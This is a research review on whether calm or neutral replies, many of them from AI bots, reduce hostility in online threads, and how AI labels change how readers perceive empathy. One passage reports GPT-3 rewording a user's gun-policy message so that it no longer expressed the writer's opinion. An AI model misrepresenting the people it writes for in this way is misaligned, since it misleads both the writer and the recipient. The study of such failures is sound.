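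The survey and the field experiments probably reached different results mainly because they compared respectful replies with different alternatives. A respectful reply can be much better than a sarcastic one and still no better than silence, so the survey result is compatible with the disappointing field experiments. The field experiments are more relevant to a platform considering a bot, since it is usually choosing between the bot and no bot. The survey is a better guide for someone who is going to reply anyway.

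Timing also matters, because people in the survey answered the counterargument immediately, while the field experiments covered weeks of posting. During those weeks, people also saw new provocations, other users' insults and posts by friends who shared their views. If seeing troll comments makes ordinary people more likely to troll, as Cheng and colleagues found, one calm reply from two weeks ago is unlikely to prevent that. A calm reply might still improve the next comment in the same thread, but neither Bär and colleagues nor Foote and colleagues measured that.

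The participants also differed. A survey volunteer who writes about healthcare has no particular reason to be hostile, whereas everyone in the field experiments had already posted something that software or researchers judged hostile, and some did so habitually. Foote and colleagues' participants had agreed to talk about their behaviour, which should have made them easier to influence than the average offender, but even they didn't measurably change.

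It's harder to say whether public or private replies work better. Private conversations gave people more room to reflect, and some did, but this didn't show in their later comments. Public replies also reach onlookers, so a study that follows only the person who wrote the hostile comment could miss a benefit to onlookers, or the harm if the reply starts a larger quarrel.

Bilewicz and colleagues report the only field result that suggests lasting improvement in people who received a bot's reply, but it has the weakest comparison group. It is too early to conclude from it that scripted, friendly replies work better than AI-written ones. X in 2024 also differed from Reddit a few years earlier, and Bär and colleagues suggest that people on X had come to expect fewer consequences for hateful posts.

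### The missing test of a neutral tone

None of these experiments isolates the effect of emotional neutrality. Foote and colleagues' bots were warm, Bilewicz and colleagues' bot was chummy, and Podolak and colleagues' bot argued casually for one side. Wang and colleagues tested positive and negative tones but not a neutral one. Bär and colleagues asked for neutral AI warnings, but these also differed from the other replies in their message or in how closely they addressed the post.

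Heide-Jørgensen and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of tone when they compared evidence-based arguments with emotional ones. The evidence-based arguments presumably showed less feeling, and they drew better replies. But the emotional ones only said that the writer was upset, angry or sad, and gave no reason to disagree. The six-point difference could therefore come entirely from having an argument to answer, rather than from tone.

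The researchers left out a neutral version because they thought a minimal reply such as "I disagree" would give people too little to respond to. But a neutral reply can also make a specific claim that people can dispute, such as "The council approved repairs to the wall in 2019."

A better test could start with one of Bär and colleagues' warnings and ask a model to rewrite it in a flat, a warm and an indignant tone, keeping the facts, length and position the same. Readers who don't know the study's purpose could check that the versions differ only in tone. The researchers would then post the versions at random under hateful comments, leave some comments unanswered, and record the next few replies in each thread and what the hateful commenters post over the following month.

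## Whether neutrality or being heard does the work

A calm reply may include acknowledgement, a question or a useful fact as well as a level tone, and any of these could be what settles someone down. No experiment has separated the effects of all four. The experiments that come closest suggest that acknowledgement and questions help more than a level tone, although the benefits are small and may not last beyond the conversation.

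### A blunt bot and a listening bot

Hruschka and Appel ran two experiments in early 2025 with 1,035 adults in the United States. Participants rated their views on the war in Ukraine, the budget deficit, gun regulation and energy policy. They then explained their most extreme view in at least three sentences, and a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini argued against it. Participants knew they were talking to an AI and had to send it at least six messages.

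The researchers gave the bot different instructions for different people. The blunt version argued firmly and avoided phrases that might signal openness. The receptive version used conversational receptiveness, a measured set of phrasings (hedges, acknowledgement, few flat denials) that signal openness to an opposing view. The listening version did this too and also used active listening, mainly by asking questions about the person's view. A control group chatted pleasantly with a bot about firefighters.

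The blunt and listening bots made people's opinions less extreme by about the same amount. Compared with the control chat, the effect size *d* was 0.28 for the blunt bot and 0.27 for the listening bot. This measure is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. Here, 0.27 is roughly a third of a point on an 11-point scale. The average person who talked to the listening bot moderated their view more than about 61% of the control group did.

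The two styles had different effects on affective polarization. Participants rated how warmly they felt towards someone who disagreed with them on the issue, from 0 to 100. They also rated that person on traits such as selfishness, intelligence and open-mindedness. In the table, a positive number means the first bot left people with a better view of their opponents.

| Comparison | Traits (*d*) | Warmth (*d*) |
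|---|---|---|
| Listening bot vs control chat, both experiments | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Listening bot vs blunt bot, both experiments | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Receptive bot vs control chat, first experiment | 0.21 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |
| Receptive bot vs blunt bot, first experiment | 0.33 | 0.55 |

A counterargument could therefore moderate someone's opinion regardless of how the bot phrased it, but only the listening bot made people feel warmer towards their opponents than a chat about firefighters did.

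This comparison is between listening and bluntness, not emotional neutrality. The blunt bot was instructed to use wording that signals a closed mind, whereas a flat reply such as "The council approved repairs to the wall in 2019" neither dismisses the other person's view nor acknowledges it. Warmth ratings were 0.23 higher with the listening bot than with the control chat and 0.55 higher than with the blunt bot, so the blunt bot probably left people about 0.3 colder than the control chat did. More than half of the gap between the two bots may therefore be harm from bluntness. A neutral bot might avoid that harm without providing the benefit of listening.

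The results show that receptive wording is better than blunt wording, but they leave open how much the questions added. Receptiveness alone didn't beat the control chat, but the researchers tested the receptive bot only in the first experiment, where each group had roughly 127 people, too few to detect a small benefit reliably. They then dropped it because its effects hadn't differed from the listening bot's. None of the bots in that first experiment significantly changed how extreme people's opinions were.

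People also became more receptive themselves when they talked to the listening bot (*d* = 0.61 compared with the blunt bot). In the second experiment, this effect disappeared when they went on to reply to another participant's opinion on a different topic. They said they were more willing to talk to someone who disagreed with them (*d* = 0.29), but the researchers didn't check whether they later did.

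A friendlier style doesn't always help. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026), 469 people either debated an AI that was trying to win or discussed an issue with one that was looking for common ground. When people defended their own view, the gap between how they rated allies and opponents shrank by 0.34 standard deviations after a debate and 0.27 after a discussion, but the difference wasn't significant. The friendlier style did better only when people had to argue against their own view (*d* = 0.26).

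This may not contradict the earlier result. A debater can try to win while still responding to what an opponent says, whereas Hruschka and Appel's blunt bot was told not to respond graciously. If this difference explains the results, people may mind being dismissed more than being opposed.

### Restating, validating or being polite

A language model can also help people listen to each other. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) describes an October 2022 experiment that paired up 1,574 people who disagreed about American gun laws. In some pairs, OpenAI's GPT-3 suggested three rewordings of one person's message before it was sent. That person could send one of these, edit it or keep their own words. The instructions didn't mention that the suggestions came from an AI.

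| Rewording | What it did | Part of an example | Share of accepted rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restatement | Repeated the partner's main point | "I hear what you're saying about how guns can be used…" | 30% |
| Validation | Treated the partner's view as legitimate without agreeing | "I see that you're worried about people with mental health issues…" | 30% |
| Politeness | Softened the message | "Actually, I think that our background checks are pretty thorough." | 40% |

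The partners of people who received suggestions reported better conversations and became more willing to respect opponents' views in general. These effects reached about 6–7% in conversations long enough for four suggestions, though fewer than half of participants had conversations that long. People's views on gun policy didn't change. The researchers found no lasting effects when they contacted participants again nearly three months later.

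The experiment can't show which of the three rewordings worked best, because people saw them all together and chose for themselves. Senders chose the polite version somewhat more often, but their partners may have preferred to receive a different one. The polite version also requires the smallest concession from someone who is annoyed.

The changes in wording are a better clue. The chosen rewordings contained many more hedges and acknowledgements than the originals, and more positive words. But their average toxicity score was only 0.02 lower on a scale from 0 to 1, and scores from Google's sentiment classifier, which measures how positive or negative a text is, did not change significantly. The original messages evidently weren't very hostile, so feeling understood is a more plausible explanation for the partners' better experience than the removal of anger or insults.

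The suggestions may also have affected messages that GPT-3 didn't reword. Toxicity, threats and insults fell in the rest of the conversation after the first suggestion, while pairs without the assistant showed no significant change.

One published example shows how acknowledgement can go wrong. Someone had written that mentally unstable people are usually stable enough to get a gun. GPT-3's validating version first agreed that such people shouldn't have guns, which the writer hadn't said, and then changed the claim to one about mentally *stable* people. The writer's partner might have felt understood, but the message no longer expressed the writer's opinion.

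### Cooling people's emotions directly

If strong emotion makes people hostile, asking them to calm down before they read might help. Celadin, Panizza and Capraro (2024), in *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges*, tested this with 4,081 people in the United States. Participants scrolled through an imitation Facebook feed with 14 posts that ranged from harmless to hateful. Most participants first read one of seven short messages, or nudges, while a control group read none.

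One nudge asked people to let their negative emotions cool down. The others asked them to consider:

- what other people would do
- what other people would approve of
- what they themselves thought was right
- what was rational
- how others felt
- their own reputation.

None of the nudges significantly reduced engagement with harmful posts. The message about what others would do had the largest effect, but it raised engagement with the most harmless posts, from an estimated 1.65 to 2.77 actions per ten posts, while engagement with the most harmful stayed at about 1.15. The cooling message widened the gap between engagement with harmless and harmful posts. The researchers think this came from a slight rise for harmless posts and a slight fall for harmful ones, neither of which was clear by itself.

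Engagement is also an odd measure of civility. Celadin and colleagues added up reactions, comments and shares, so an angry reaction to a racist post counted the same as a like. A general request to cool down is very different from a calm answer to something a person has just said. The nudge about other people's feelings did no better, but it was a request to understand someone else and didn't make participants feel understood.

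Enríquez's *Beyond argumentation* makes a more useful comparison in two experiments with 5,000 participants. In the first, a bot asked people to set out the arguments for their own view on restricting guns on mental health grounds. Among people with extreme positions, those who used this bot moderated their views more than those who did an AI exercise in regulating their emotions, wrote down their thoughts alone or had an AI correct their grammar. The bot introduced no outside information, according to *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026).

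In the second experiment, which covered abortion, handguns and voter ID, people with extreme views also donated more across party lines and endorsed fewer extreme comments after talking to the questioning bot. An analysis of the transcripts suggests that people considered other perspectives more, although their arguments didn't improve. Only some of the effects lasted a month.

This is some of the clearest evidence that having to explain yourself can have more effect than calming down. But the experiments were about extreme opinions, and someone can hold a moderate opinion on gun laws and still insult everyone who disagrees.

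### Asking a hostile person to understand the target

A reply can also ask the person who posted something hateful to imagine how it feels to read it. In *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups*, Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues (2025) tested such replies between November 2021 and January 2022 on people who had posted a total of 2,102 xenophobic tweets. People wrote the replies and posted them from accounts the researchers had set up.

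Of the three perspective replies, one asked the tweet's author to imagine being a member of the group they had attacked, another asked them to remember the last time someone attacked them on Twitter, and the third described how such tweets had hurt a friend or colleague. A fourth kind of reply only expressed disapproval, for example, "I understand you're angry, but you shouldn't use language like this."

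| Reply | Authors who deleted the tweet | Average likes on the tweet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1% | 1.98 |
| Disapproval | 6.6% | 1.50 |
| Perspective, all three kinds | 8.7% | 0.91 |

Only the increase in deletions after the perspective replies was clearly significant. The fall in likes was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests, and part of it occurred because they counted deleted tweets as having no likes. Xenophobic tweets made up 0.6% of later tweets in the group without a reply and 0.3% in both other groups, but those differences could easily be due to chance.

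The disapproving reply had no significant effect on any of these outcomes, even though it is calm and names the author's anger. Perhaps its second half cancels the first, so that it reads much like "Please calm down." However, the perspective replies didn't do significantly better, so Gennaro and colleagues haven't established that those replies are the better choice.

The perspective replies didn't reliably win people over, either. Of the 418 answers from the original posters, 180 repeated the attack or directed one at the account that had replied, 225 were neutral and 13 were apologetic. A later experiment on X by Bär and colleagues found that AI-generated appeals to empathy made people less likely to delete a hateful post. The different result could come from the wording, the change of platform or the use of AI, and neither experiment shows which.

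Gennaro and colleagues considered including a neutral reply but decided against it because any response might help the xenophobic tweet reach more people. This risk exists however readers feel about the reply. A bot that answers every hateful post with neutral information, such as the date of a council meeting, may still help those posts reach more people.

A reply doesn't have to be neutral in stance to keep hostility down. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* analysed more than 130,000 discussions on German Twitter over four years from 2015. The least hate, toxicity and extremity followed replies that plainly stated an opinion without insulting anyone, even without facts to support it. The researchers matched similar tweets to make the comparison fairer, but they didn't choose who replied or how, so people may have been more willing to give a plain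 opinion in threads where they expected a civil answer.

### What the AI mediation studies measured

Mediation should be a good test of whether being heard matters, since listening to both sides is part of a mediator's job. Language models look impressive in this research, but most of the studies asked people or other models to judge a mediator's messages. Very few measured what happened to the people in the dispute.

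In *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, Hale, Kim and colleagues used role-played disputes between a buyer who had expected a Kobe Bryant basketball jersey and a seller who denied having promised one. In their first study, GPT-4 and untrained people each read old disputes and wrote a message at the point where they would step in. Of 106 observers who compared the two without knowing which was which, 71 preferred GPT-4's message. The observers also rated GPT-4's messages as more likely to lead to a resolution (7.4 out of 10, compared with 6.3 for the people's). The buyers and sellers never saw these messages.

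The second study put 98 untrained mediators into live disputes. Their interventions made little difference: 81% of disputes ended in agreement when the mediator stepped in, and 77% did when the mediator didn't. The researchers then asked GPT-4o when it would have intervened. Among the half of mediators whose timing was closest to the model's, 11% of disputes ended without agreement, compared with 29% among the rest.

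Hale and colleagues take this as a sign that models could mediate well, but there is a simpler explanation. In a friendly dispute, both the human mediator and GPT-4o might have decided to say nothing, which the researchers' formula would have counted as perfect similarity. Friendly disputes also tend to end in agreement. Mediators whose messages served the same purpose as GPT-4o's also had significantly fewer failures. This is better evidence because it excludes mediators who stayed silent, but it still doesn't show how a buyer or seller would react to a model.

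Tan and colleagues (2024) made the other comparison with untrained mediators. According to Hale and colleagues, the models did at least as well as the novices, but Tan's team had written the dispute dialogues themselves.

*From Moderation to Mediation* used real quarrels from 737 Reddit posts but didn't test mediation on the people who had quarrelled. One language model scored the mediators' messages, and another imitated the users' next comments. The paper reports that mediation reduced toxicity in these simulated threads, with little change in how argumentative they were. But its table of results has no figures for threads without mediation, so readers can't see how large the reduction was. A model that is good at writing polite text may also have made the simulated users unrealistically polite.

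| Study | Who wrote the replies | Whose response the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Models and untrained people | No live disputants; invented disputes |
| Hale and colleagues, first study | GPT-4 and untrained people | Observers |
| Hale and colleagues, second study | Untrained people | Live disputants playing a role |
| *From Moderation to Mediation* | Twelve models | Other models |

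Ratings of text can be particularly misleading about acknowledgement. When Jundi and colleagues asked people to score replies one at a time, they scored a language model's replies above those of professional moderators on almost every quality, including encouragement and curiosity. When people saw both side by side, they slightly preferred the professionals' replies. The professionals' scores were also more closely related than the model's to whether the reply addressed a real problem in the comment. The researchers suspect that the model earned some of its high scores for form. A reply that opens with thanks and closes with a question can seem attentive until readers compare it with one that addresses what the person said.

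### What a reply needs besides a level tone

The most important thing to add to a neutral reply is evidence that the replier has understood the particular complaint. The gun-control conversations support this best, because they involved real opponents and their partners reported feeling more understood. Hruschka and Appel's results are consistent with this. A stock phrase such as "I hear you" probably isn't enough, and an inaccurate restatement could easily make an angry person angrier.

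A reply also needs to give the person something to answer, such as a fact, an opinion or a real question, which may be why evidence worked better than emotion in Heide-Jørgensen and colleagues' experiment. In experiments with 600 people in India and the United States, Vashistha and colleagues (2024) found that people gave more weight to logic and facts when judging whether a comment was constructive, while a language model gave more weight to politeness and balance. By default, a bot may therefore write replies with more courtesy and less substance than readers want.

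For the person whose mother's kitchen flooded, a reply with these ingredients might read: "You've waited ten years for this wall, and now nobody at the council will answer the phone. The council approved the repairs in 2019, and work starts in March. Has anyone told your mother what help she can get before then?" This reply is as level in tone as the flat one and includes the same facts, but it also mentions the delay, the unanswered calls and the mother, and asks whether she knows what help she can get before the repairs start.

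Nobody has tested that reply against the flat one, and Foote and colleagues' results suggest that it might not make a habitually hostile person any kinder the following week. The flood victim is a more promising case, because she is angry about something specific and hasn't attacked anyone. But if the bot can't find out what help her mother could get, its question may only make her explain everything again.

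## Whether readers object to the tone or to the machine

A reader may dislike the reply "The council approved repairs to the wall in 2019. Work starts in March" because it is flat or because a machine wrote it. The two reasons are hard to tell apart in a real thread, since the flattest reply often comes from the bot. The difference matters because a developer can address flatness by instructing the model to write more warmly, but warmer replies may only give readers who object to the machine a new reason to be annoyed.

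### How an experiment can separate the two

An experimenter could write a flat and a warm version of one reply to the flood victim, with the same facts in both. Half the readers of each version would see a label saying a neighbour wrote it, and the other half would see a label saying an AI wrote it. The experimenter would assign readers to these four groups at random.

Comparing the flat groups with the warm ones shows the effect of tone, and comparing the two labels shows the effect of who readers believe wrote the reply. The experimenter can also check whether warmth helps more under one label than the other, which would be an interaction.

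| What readers object to | Effect of a warmer tone | Effect of the AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Flatness only | Helps equally under both labels | None |
| The machine only | None | Hurts both versions equally |
| Flatness and the machine, separately | Helps equally under both labels | Hurts both versions equally |
| Warmth that a machine can't mean | Helps less under the AI label | Hurts the warm version more |

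Most experiments on AI labels have used only sympathetic replies, so they are much better at measuring how much the label puts readers off than how much a flat tone does. Several also varied whether a person or an AI actually wrote the text, which shows whether people prefer an AI's wording when their beliefs about the author are held constant.

### What an AI label costs

Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, asked people to record themselves describing a complicated situation in their lives. Each person later received a written reply, either from another participant or from Microsoft's Bing Chat. The researchers told some people the truth about who had written it and misled the others. In total, 456 people rated the replies they received.

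*실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, a Korean course page on statistics, reruns the study's public data and gives these averages on scales from 1 to 7:

| Rating | AI label | Human label | AI wrote it | A person wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling heard | 5.13 | 5.81 | 5.74 | 5.17 |
| Accuracy of the reply | 5.44 | 5.75 | 5.92 | 5.24 |
| Feeling that the responder understood | 5.09 | 5.80 | 5.79 | 5.07 |
| Connection to the responder | 3.94 | 4.88 | 4.71 | 4.07 |

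Bing Chat's wording made people feel more heard by 0.57 points, and the AI label made them feel less heard by 0.68. These effects nearly cancel out, so people who received an AI reply labelled as AI felt about as heard as those who received a human reply labelled as human. There was no sign that the label's effect depended on who wrote the reply, so it made people feel less heard by about as much when a person had written the text. A neighbour whose careful comment sounds like a chatbot could leave people feeling less heard for the same reason.

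The AI label reduced accuracy ratings by only 0.32 points but connection ratings by 0.93. People mostly accepted that a machine had understood their situation but still felt less close to it. People don't look for closeness in a reply that gives the date of some repairs, so a label might lower its ratings less than those of a sympathetic reply.

The experiment can't confirm that, because none of the replies was meant to be flat. When one participant described a co-worker who kept failing to clear a lottery machine, Bing Chat called the situation frustrating and stressful, said sorry, and added, "You deserve better." The human responders also had instructions to make the other person feel understood.

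Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, ran nine studies with 6,282 people. An AI wrote all the replies and only the label changed, so differences in wording couldn't explain the results. In the first study, people described a recent emotional experience and received a reply labelled as coming from an AI or another participant. Across the studies, people rated replies with the human label as more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. Those who saw a human label but suspected that an AI had helped gave lower ratings.

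One set of studies came closer to varying tone and label together. The researchers prompted the AI to emphasize understanding the person's feelings, sharing them, or caring about the person. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, replies that expressed shared feeling or care seemed more empathic when people thought a human had written them, but the label made almost no difference to replies that showed understanding.

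If the pattern holds in public threads, an AI label should do much less damage to "It sounds like you're furious about the ten-year wait" than to "Oh no, that's awful, I'm so sorry."

Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the first study with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and analysed ratings from 272 people. The label's effect was somewhat larger than in the original (*d* = 0.47 vs. 0.34). It was also significant for shared feeling and care but not for understanding. This is modest support for the pattern, because in a sample this small a nonsignificant effect can be nearly as large as a significant one.

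Crediting a human alongside the AI may not make a reply seem more empathic. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, told people that medical advice came from a human, an AI, or both. Advice labelled as human seemed more empathic than advice labelled as AI (*d* = 0.27), and the joint label did no better than the AI label. The labels didn't affect how easy the advice seemed to understand, so people weren't rating it lower on everything. If a platform adds "reviewed by our moderators" to a bot's reply, readers could still treat it as the bot's.

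### Do people still mind in 2026?

*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) found less objection to the machine. Participants read advice to a friend facing a possible breakup, with half the texts written by people and half by GPT-4. In the first experiment, with 641 people, GPT-4's advice scored higher for overall quality (4.02 out of 5, compared with 3.58), and the label had no significant effect.

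However, many people hadn't taken in the label. The researchers excluded 288 of the 931 who started because they failed a question about their instructions. In a second experiment with 500 people, the researchers repeated the label on every page and added an icon of a person or a robot. This time the AI label lowered ratings of overall quality from 3.91 to 3.60. It also lowered emotional empathy, the impression that the author had felt or lived through something similar, from 3.41 to 3.08.

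In Festor and colleagues' experiments, the AI label seems to have lowered ratings slightly. They describe the evidence for a bias against AI as limited, but that depends partly on their strict cut-off for significance (*p* < 0.01). With the usual cut-off of 0.05, the label would have significantly lowered all four ratings in the second experiment and overall quality in the first. In the first experiment, every average was also lower under the AI label than under the human one.

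One reason the label's effect was smaller than in Yin and colleagues' experiment may be that the readers were judging advice to somebody else. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* also relied on outsiders, who preferred AI replies even to those of trained crisis responders, and even when they knew which were which. In the flood thread, a label might therefore bother the woman whose mother's kitchen flooded a bit more than the neighbours, who are outsiders. But the experiments differed in other ways too. Festor and colleagues had picked the 50 most human-sounding texts from each source, and people may mind a label less when the text doesn't sound like a machine.

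Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) report four studies in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*. In the first three, participants imagined a situation, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had just died. They then picked a reply from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI", and the labels were true.

| Study | Participants | Chose the human deck | How much higher the AI replies scored, out of 7 |
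|---|---|---|---|
| First | 152 | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| Second | 196 | 57.8% | 0.83 for empathy, 0.84 for feeling heard |
| Third, with specially selected human replies | 195 | 62.1% | 0.18 for empathy, 0.21 for feeling heard |

People thus leaned towards a human before reading the replies but preferred the AI's words afterwards. The fourth study used people's own experiences and supported the same conclusion. A review by Ong and colleagues, *AI-Generated Empathy* (2026), found the same pattern across the wider research. People rated AI wording higher, rated text lower when they thought an AI wrote it, and still preferred human empathy.

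People in a thread often can't choose whether an AI replies to them. An X user who summons Grok has chosen to hear from an AI, but the person Grok then answers may not have wanted its opinion. Nobody in these experiments received a reply they hadn't agreed to, in front of an audience, while arguing with someone.

Wenger and colleagues also found that people thought the AI had put more effort into its replies than the humans had. The more effort people saw in a reply, the more heard they felt. This is a correlation, but it suggests that readers may also dislike "Work starts in March" because it looks as though it took no effort, which would be just as true if a neighbour had posted it.

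### When a warmer tone seems insincere

As Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) point out, people generally see AI as unable to feel, care or be emotionally invested in a relationship. They may therefore find "I'm so sorry" insincere when a bot writes it.

Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, tested how an AI label changes the effect of warm and cold messages. In their main experiment, 280 people imagined having organized a neighbourhood event with a man called John, then read a message in which he thanked them, apologized, bragged or blamed them. Some people saw a note that AI had helped write parts of the message. Everyone then rated John's warmth from 1 to 7.

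| Message | No label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Brag | 4.08 | 4.31 (no significant difference) |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 (no significant difference) |

Without a label, John seemed about 1.6 points warmer after thanks or an apology than after a brag or blame. The label cut that gap to about 0.5, removing roughly 70% of the benefit of sending a warm message. Khadpe and colleagues conclude that a label makes any message weaker evidence about its sender. The label doesn't in itself make the sender look bad, which is why John lost nothing when he bragged with a machine's help.

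People were also fairly charitable about John's reasons for using AI. The researchers counted 145 mentions of a reason in people's explanations. Half (73) were about needing help to find the right words, and only nine were about not caring. A bot doesn't get that benefit of the doubt, because there is no well-meaning person behind it struggling for words. However, brags and blame are cold rather than neutral, so the experiment can't show how much a flat message would have lost.

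Customer-service research has tested this more directly. In *Bots with Feelings* (2023), Han, Yin and Zhang varied whether a service agent expressed positive emotion and whether customers thought the agent was a human or an AI. Expressing positive emotion did less to improve customers' opinion of the service when it came from an AI, which is the interaction in the last row of the first table. The researchers attribute this to two opposing effects. Cheerfulness can spread to customers, but they don't expect a machine to have feelings, and their surprise reduces the benefit. However, a cheerful agent handling a routine request is very different from a sympathetic one answering someone whose house has flooded.

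In *Blame the Bot* (2022), Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues analysed service chats from a telecommunications company and ran four experiments on chatbots with human-like features, such as a name and a face. Customers who arrived angry were less satisfied when the chatbot was more human-like, thought worse of the company and were less inclined to buy from it again. Customers who weren't angry didn't react this way. According to the researchers, people expect more competent help from a human-like bot, and angry customers react more harshly when it falls short.

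Crolic and colleagues studied the effect of a name and a face, not a sympathetic tone, so they didn't show that angry people prefer flat replies. But sympathy could easily raise expectations in the same way. If a bot called Anna says it is "so sorry" about the kitchen, the flood victim may expect it to phone the council. When it can't, she may be angrier than if a plainly mechanical bot had only given her the emergency number.

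The evidence suggests that readers discount a machine's warmth more than they resent it. John still seemed warmer after a labelled apology than after a labelled brag, and Wenger and colleagues' participants liked sympathetic replies that they knew came from an AI. A warmer tone may therefore help a bot a little, but less than it would help a neighbour. Rubin and colleagues found that the label barely affected replies that showed understanding, so showing the flood victim that the bot has understood the complaint looks safer than saying how sorry it is.

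### Readers who have to guess

Many comments that people write with AI carry no label. Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, examined how such comments go down with readers. They put 680 people in the United States into groups of five on an imitation social network. Each group had three ten-minute discussions, about cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income. Some groups had no AI. In each of the others, everyone could use one of four tools built on GPT-4o:

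- a chat assistant beside the discussion
- conversation starters, which gave ideas for joining in
- feedback on a draft comment
- suggested replies, which agreed with a comment, disagreed with it or stayed neutral.

All four tools made comments longer. In the chat groups, for instance, the average rose to 28.6 words, compared with 18.8 in groups without AI. All four also led to more dislikes. The other results varied by tool:

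| Tool | Used it at least once | For the writers | For the readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistant | 94.4% | More willing to join discussions | Comments seemed less informative and worse; lower ratings for replies |
| Conversation starters | 71.7% | More equal participation; more chance of a reply | Comments seemed less informative and worse; lower ratings for replies |
| Feedback on drafts | 74.8% | No clear change in willingness to join | Lower ratings for replies |
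| Suggested replies | 64.3% | More willing to join discussions | More "love" reactions; slightly higher ratings for replies, though the evidence was weak |

In written feedback, participants described AI text as generic, robotic or impersonal. They seem to have used "impersonal" to mean that the text could have come from anyone and didn't fit the writer's own voice, which can be true of a gushing comment as well as a flat one. The complaint probably wasn't about neutral tone, because the researchers had told GPT-4o to write informally and conversationally, like a real person on social media, and had told the chat assistant and the reply tool that they needn't be especially respectful. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* found that raters liked sympathetic replies that followed a template, but those raters weren't seeing the same template from several people in one conversation.

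Readers may also have disliked the comments because they suspected that AI had written them. On average, participants thought 13.8% of the others in their group had used AI when nobody had an AI tool, and between 37.7% and 43.6% when everybody had one. Those with the tool had good reason to suspect others, since they had just tried it themselves. This makes it more plausible that users in Bär and colleagues' experiment on X recognized AI text, as the researchers guessed. But people also suspect AI where there is none, as participants did in the groups without a tool.

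Suspicion can't be the whole explanation, because it was highest in the groups with suggested replies, and those replies were received best. A simpler explanation is that people like to be agreed with. Of the 1,197 suggestions participants selected, 49% agreed with the comment, 30% were neutral in stance and 21% disagreed. On universal basic income, the most political topic, 51% agreed. Length might also explain some of the dislikes, since a padded comment takes up more of a ten-minute discussion whoever wrote it.

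The experiment therefore can't show whether readers objected to the tone or to the machine. To find out, the researchers would need to show readers the same comments with and without a label, and compare short comments with long ones. The experiment does show that leaving out the label doesn't spare AI-assisted writers from suspicion. Anat Perry, one of Rubin's co-authors, expects this to get worse. In Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI*, she warns that messages may stop seeming sincere as people come to assume that an AI wrote all of them. To be believed, a neighbour who writes a sincere "I'm so sorry" would then need to include a detail that only a neighbour would know.

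### "Stop. Take a breath."

ChatGPT's wording changes between versions, but its users know that they are talking to an AI, so a complaint about one version's manner is unlikely to be an objection to a machine writing the replies. In early 2026, many users complained that the model GPT-5.2 Instant kept trying to soothe them. It told people to take a breath, or that they weren't broken, when they had only asked for information.

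According to Entrepreneur, users on Reddit said this made them feel "infantilized", and some cancelled their subscriptions. One said that telling someone to calm down has never calmed anyone down. 9to5Mac reported that the phrases had also become memes. On March 3, 2026, OpenAI released a replacement. In *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), OpenAI conceded that the old model could seem "cringe" and overbearing and make unwarranted assumptions about people's emotions, and promised fewer phrases like "Stop. Take a breath."

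OpenAI illustrated the change with an example in which a user asks why they can't find love in San Francisco. The older model's reply began, "First of all — you're not broken, and it's not just you." The newer model's reply began by saying that many people struggle with dating there, including attractive and socially capable people.

The older model's opening wasn't neutral, so this case isn't evidence against neutral replies. The opening offered comfort the user hadn't asked for and implied a feeling they hadn't expressed. A person who asks about dating in a particular city may be sad, curious or making conversation, but "you're not broken" suggests that they had been wondering whether they were. "Take a breath" goes further by telling people how to behave, much like "Please calm down" in the flood thread. OpenAI responded by cutting the soothing language and having the model answer sooner,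 which made the replies more neutral.

The case also doesn't count against acknowledgement. The flood victim wrote that she is angry about a ten-year wait, so a reply that mentions the wait responds to what she said. The ChatGPT users objected to a model that guessed at their feelings and then treated those guessed feelings as the problem. A bot could make the same mistake with the flood victim by telling her that she isn't a bad daughter.

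The new model still reassures users to some extent. Further down its answer about San Francisco, it tells the user "You might not be the problem" and ends by saying that the trouble is usually "Not a personal failure." OpenAI presents this answer as an improvement because it gets straight to the point, but much of the reassurance just comes later. The announcement gives percentages for the new model's accuracy but no measurements of how people felt about its tone. It shows that OpenAI took the complaints seriously, but not how far the change satisfied the people who complained.

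Some users may have liked the old manner, and people who complain on Reddit aren't a random sample. Someone who opens a chat in real distress might welcome "you're not broken". ChatGPT lets people adjust its warmth, which is sensible in a private chat. But a bot in a public thread has to use one tone for the flood victim and all her neighbours, who will also see it if it tells her to take a breath.

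## Whether AI text makes people's own speech more neutral

Those who worry that calm AI text would suppress moral anger assume that it changes what people write themselves. This could happen to the mother in the water thread in three ways. She might pick up the even tone of the replies she reads (imitation). She might ask a writing tool to improve her comment and post a milder version (rewording). Or AI replies might fill so much of the thread that strong feeling looks out of place, and she keeps quiet (crowding out).

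| Route | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|
| Imitation | After reading neutral AI text, people write more neutrally on their own than people who read something else |
| Rewording | Readers see less feeling, or a weaker stance, in a writer's AI-assisted version than in the same writer's unaided one |
| Crowding out | In threads with many neutral AI replies, people who are just as angry post fewer angry comments or none |

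Researchers have good evidence on rewording, mixed evidence on imitation and almost none on crowding out.

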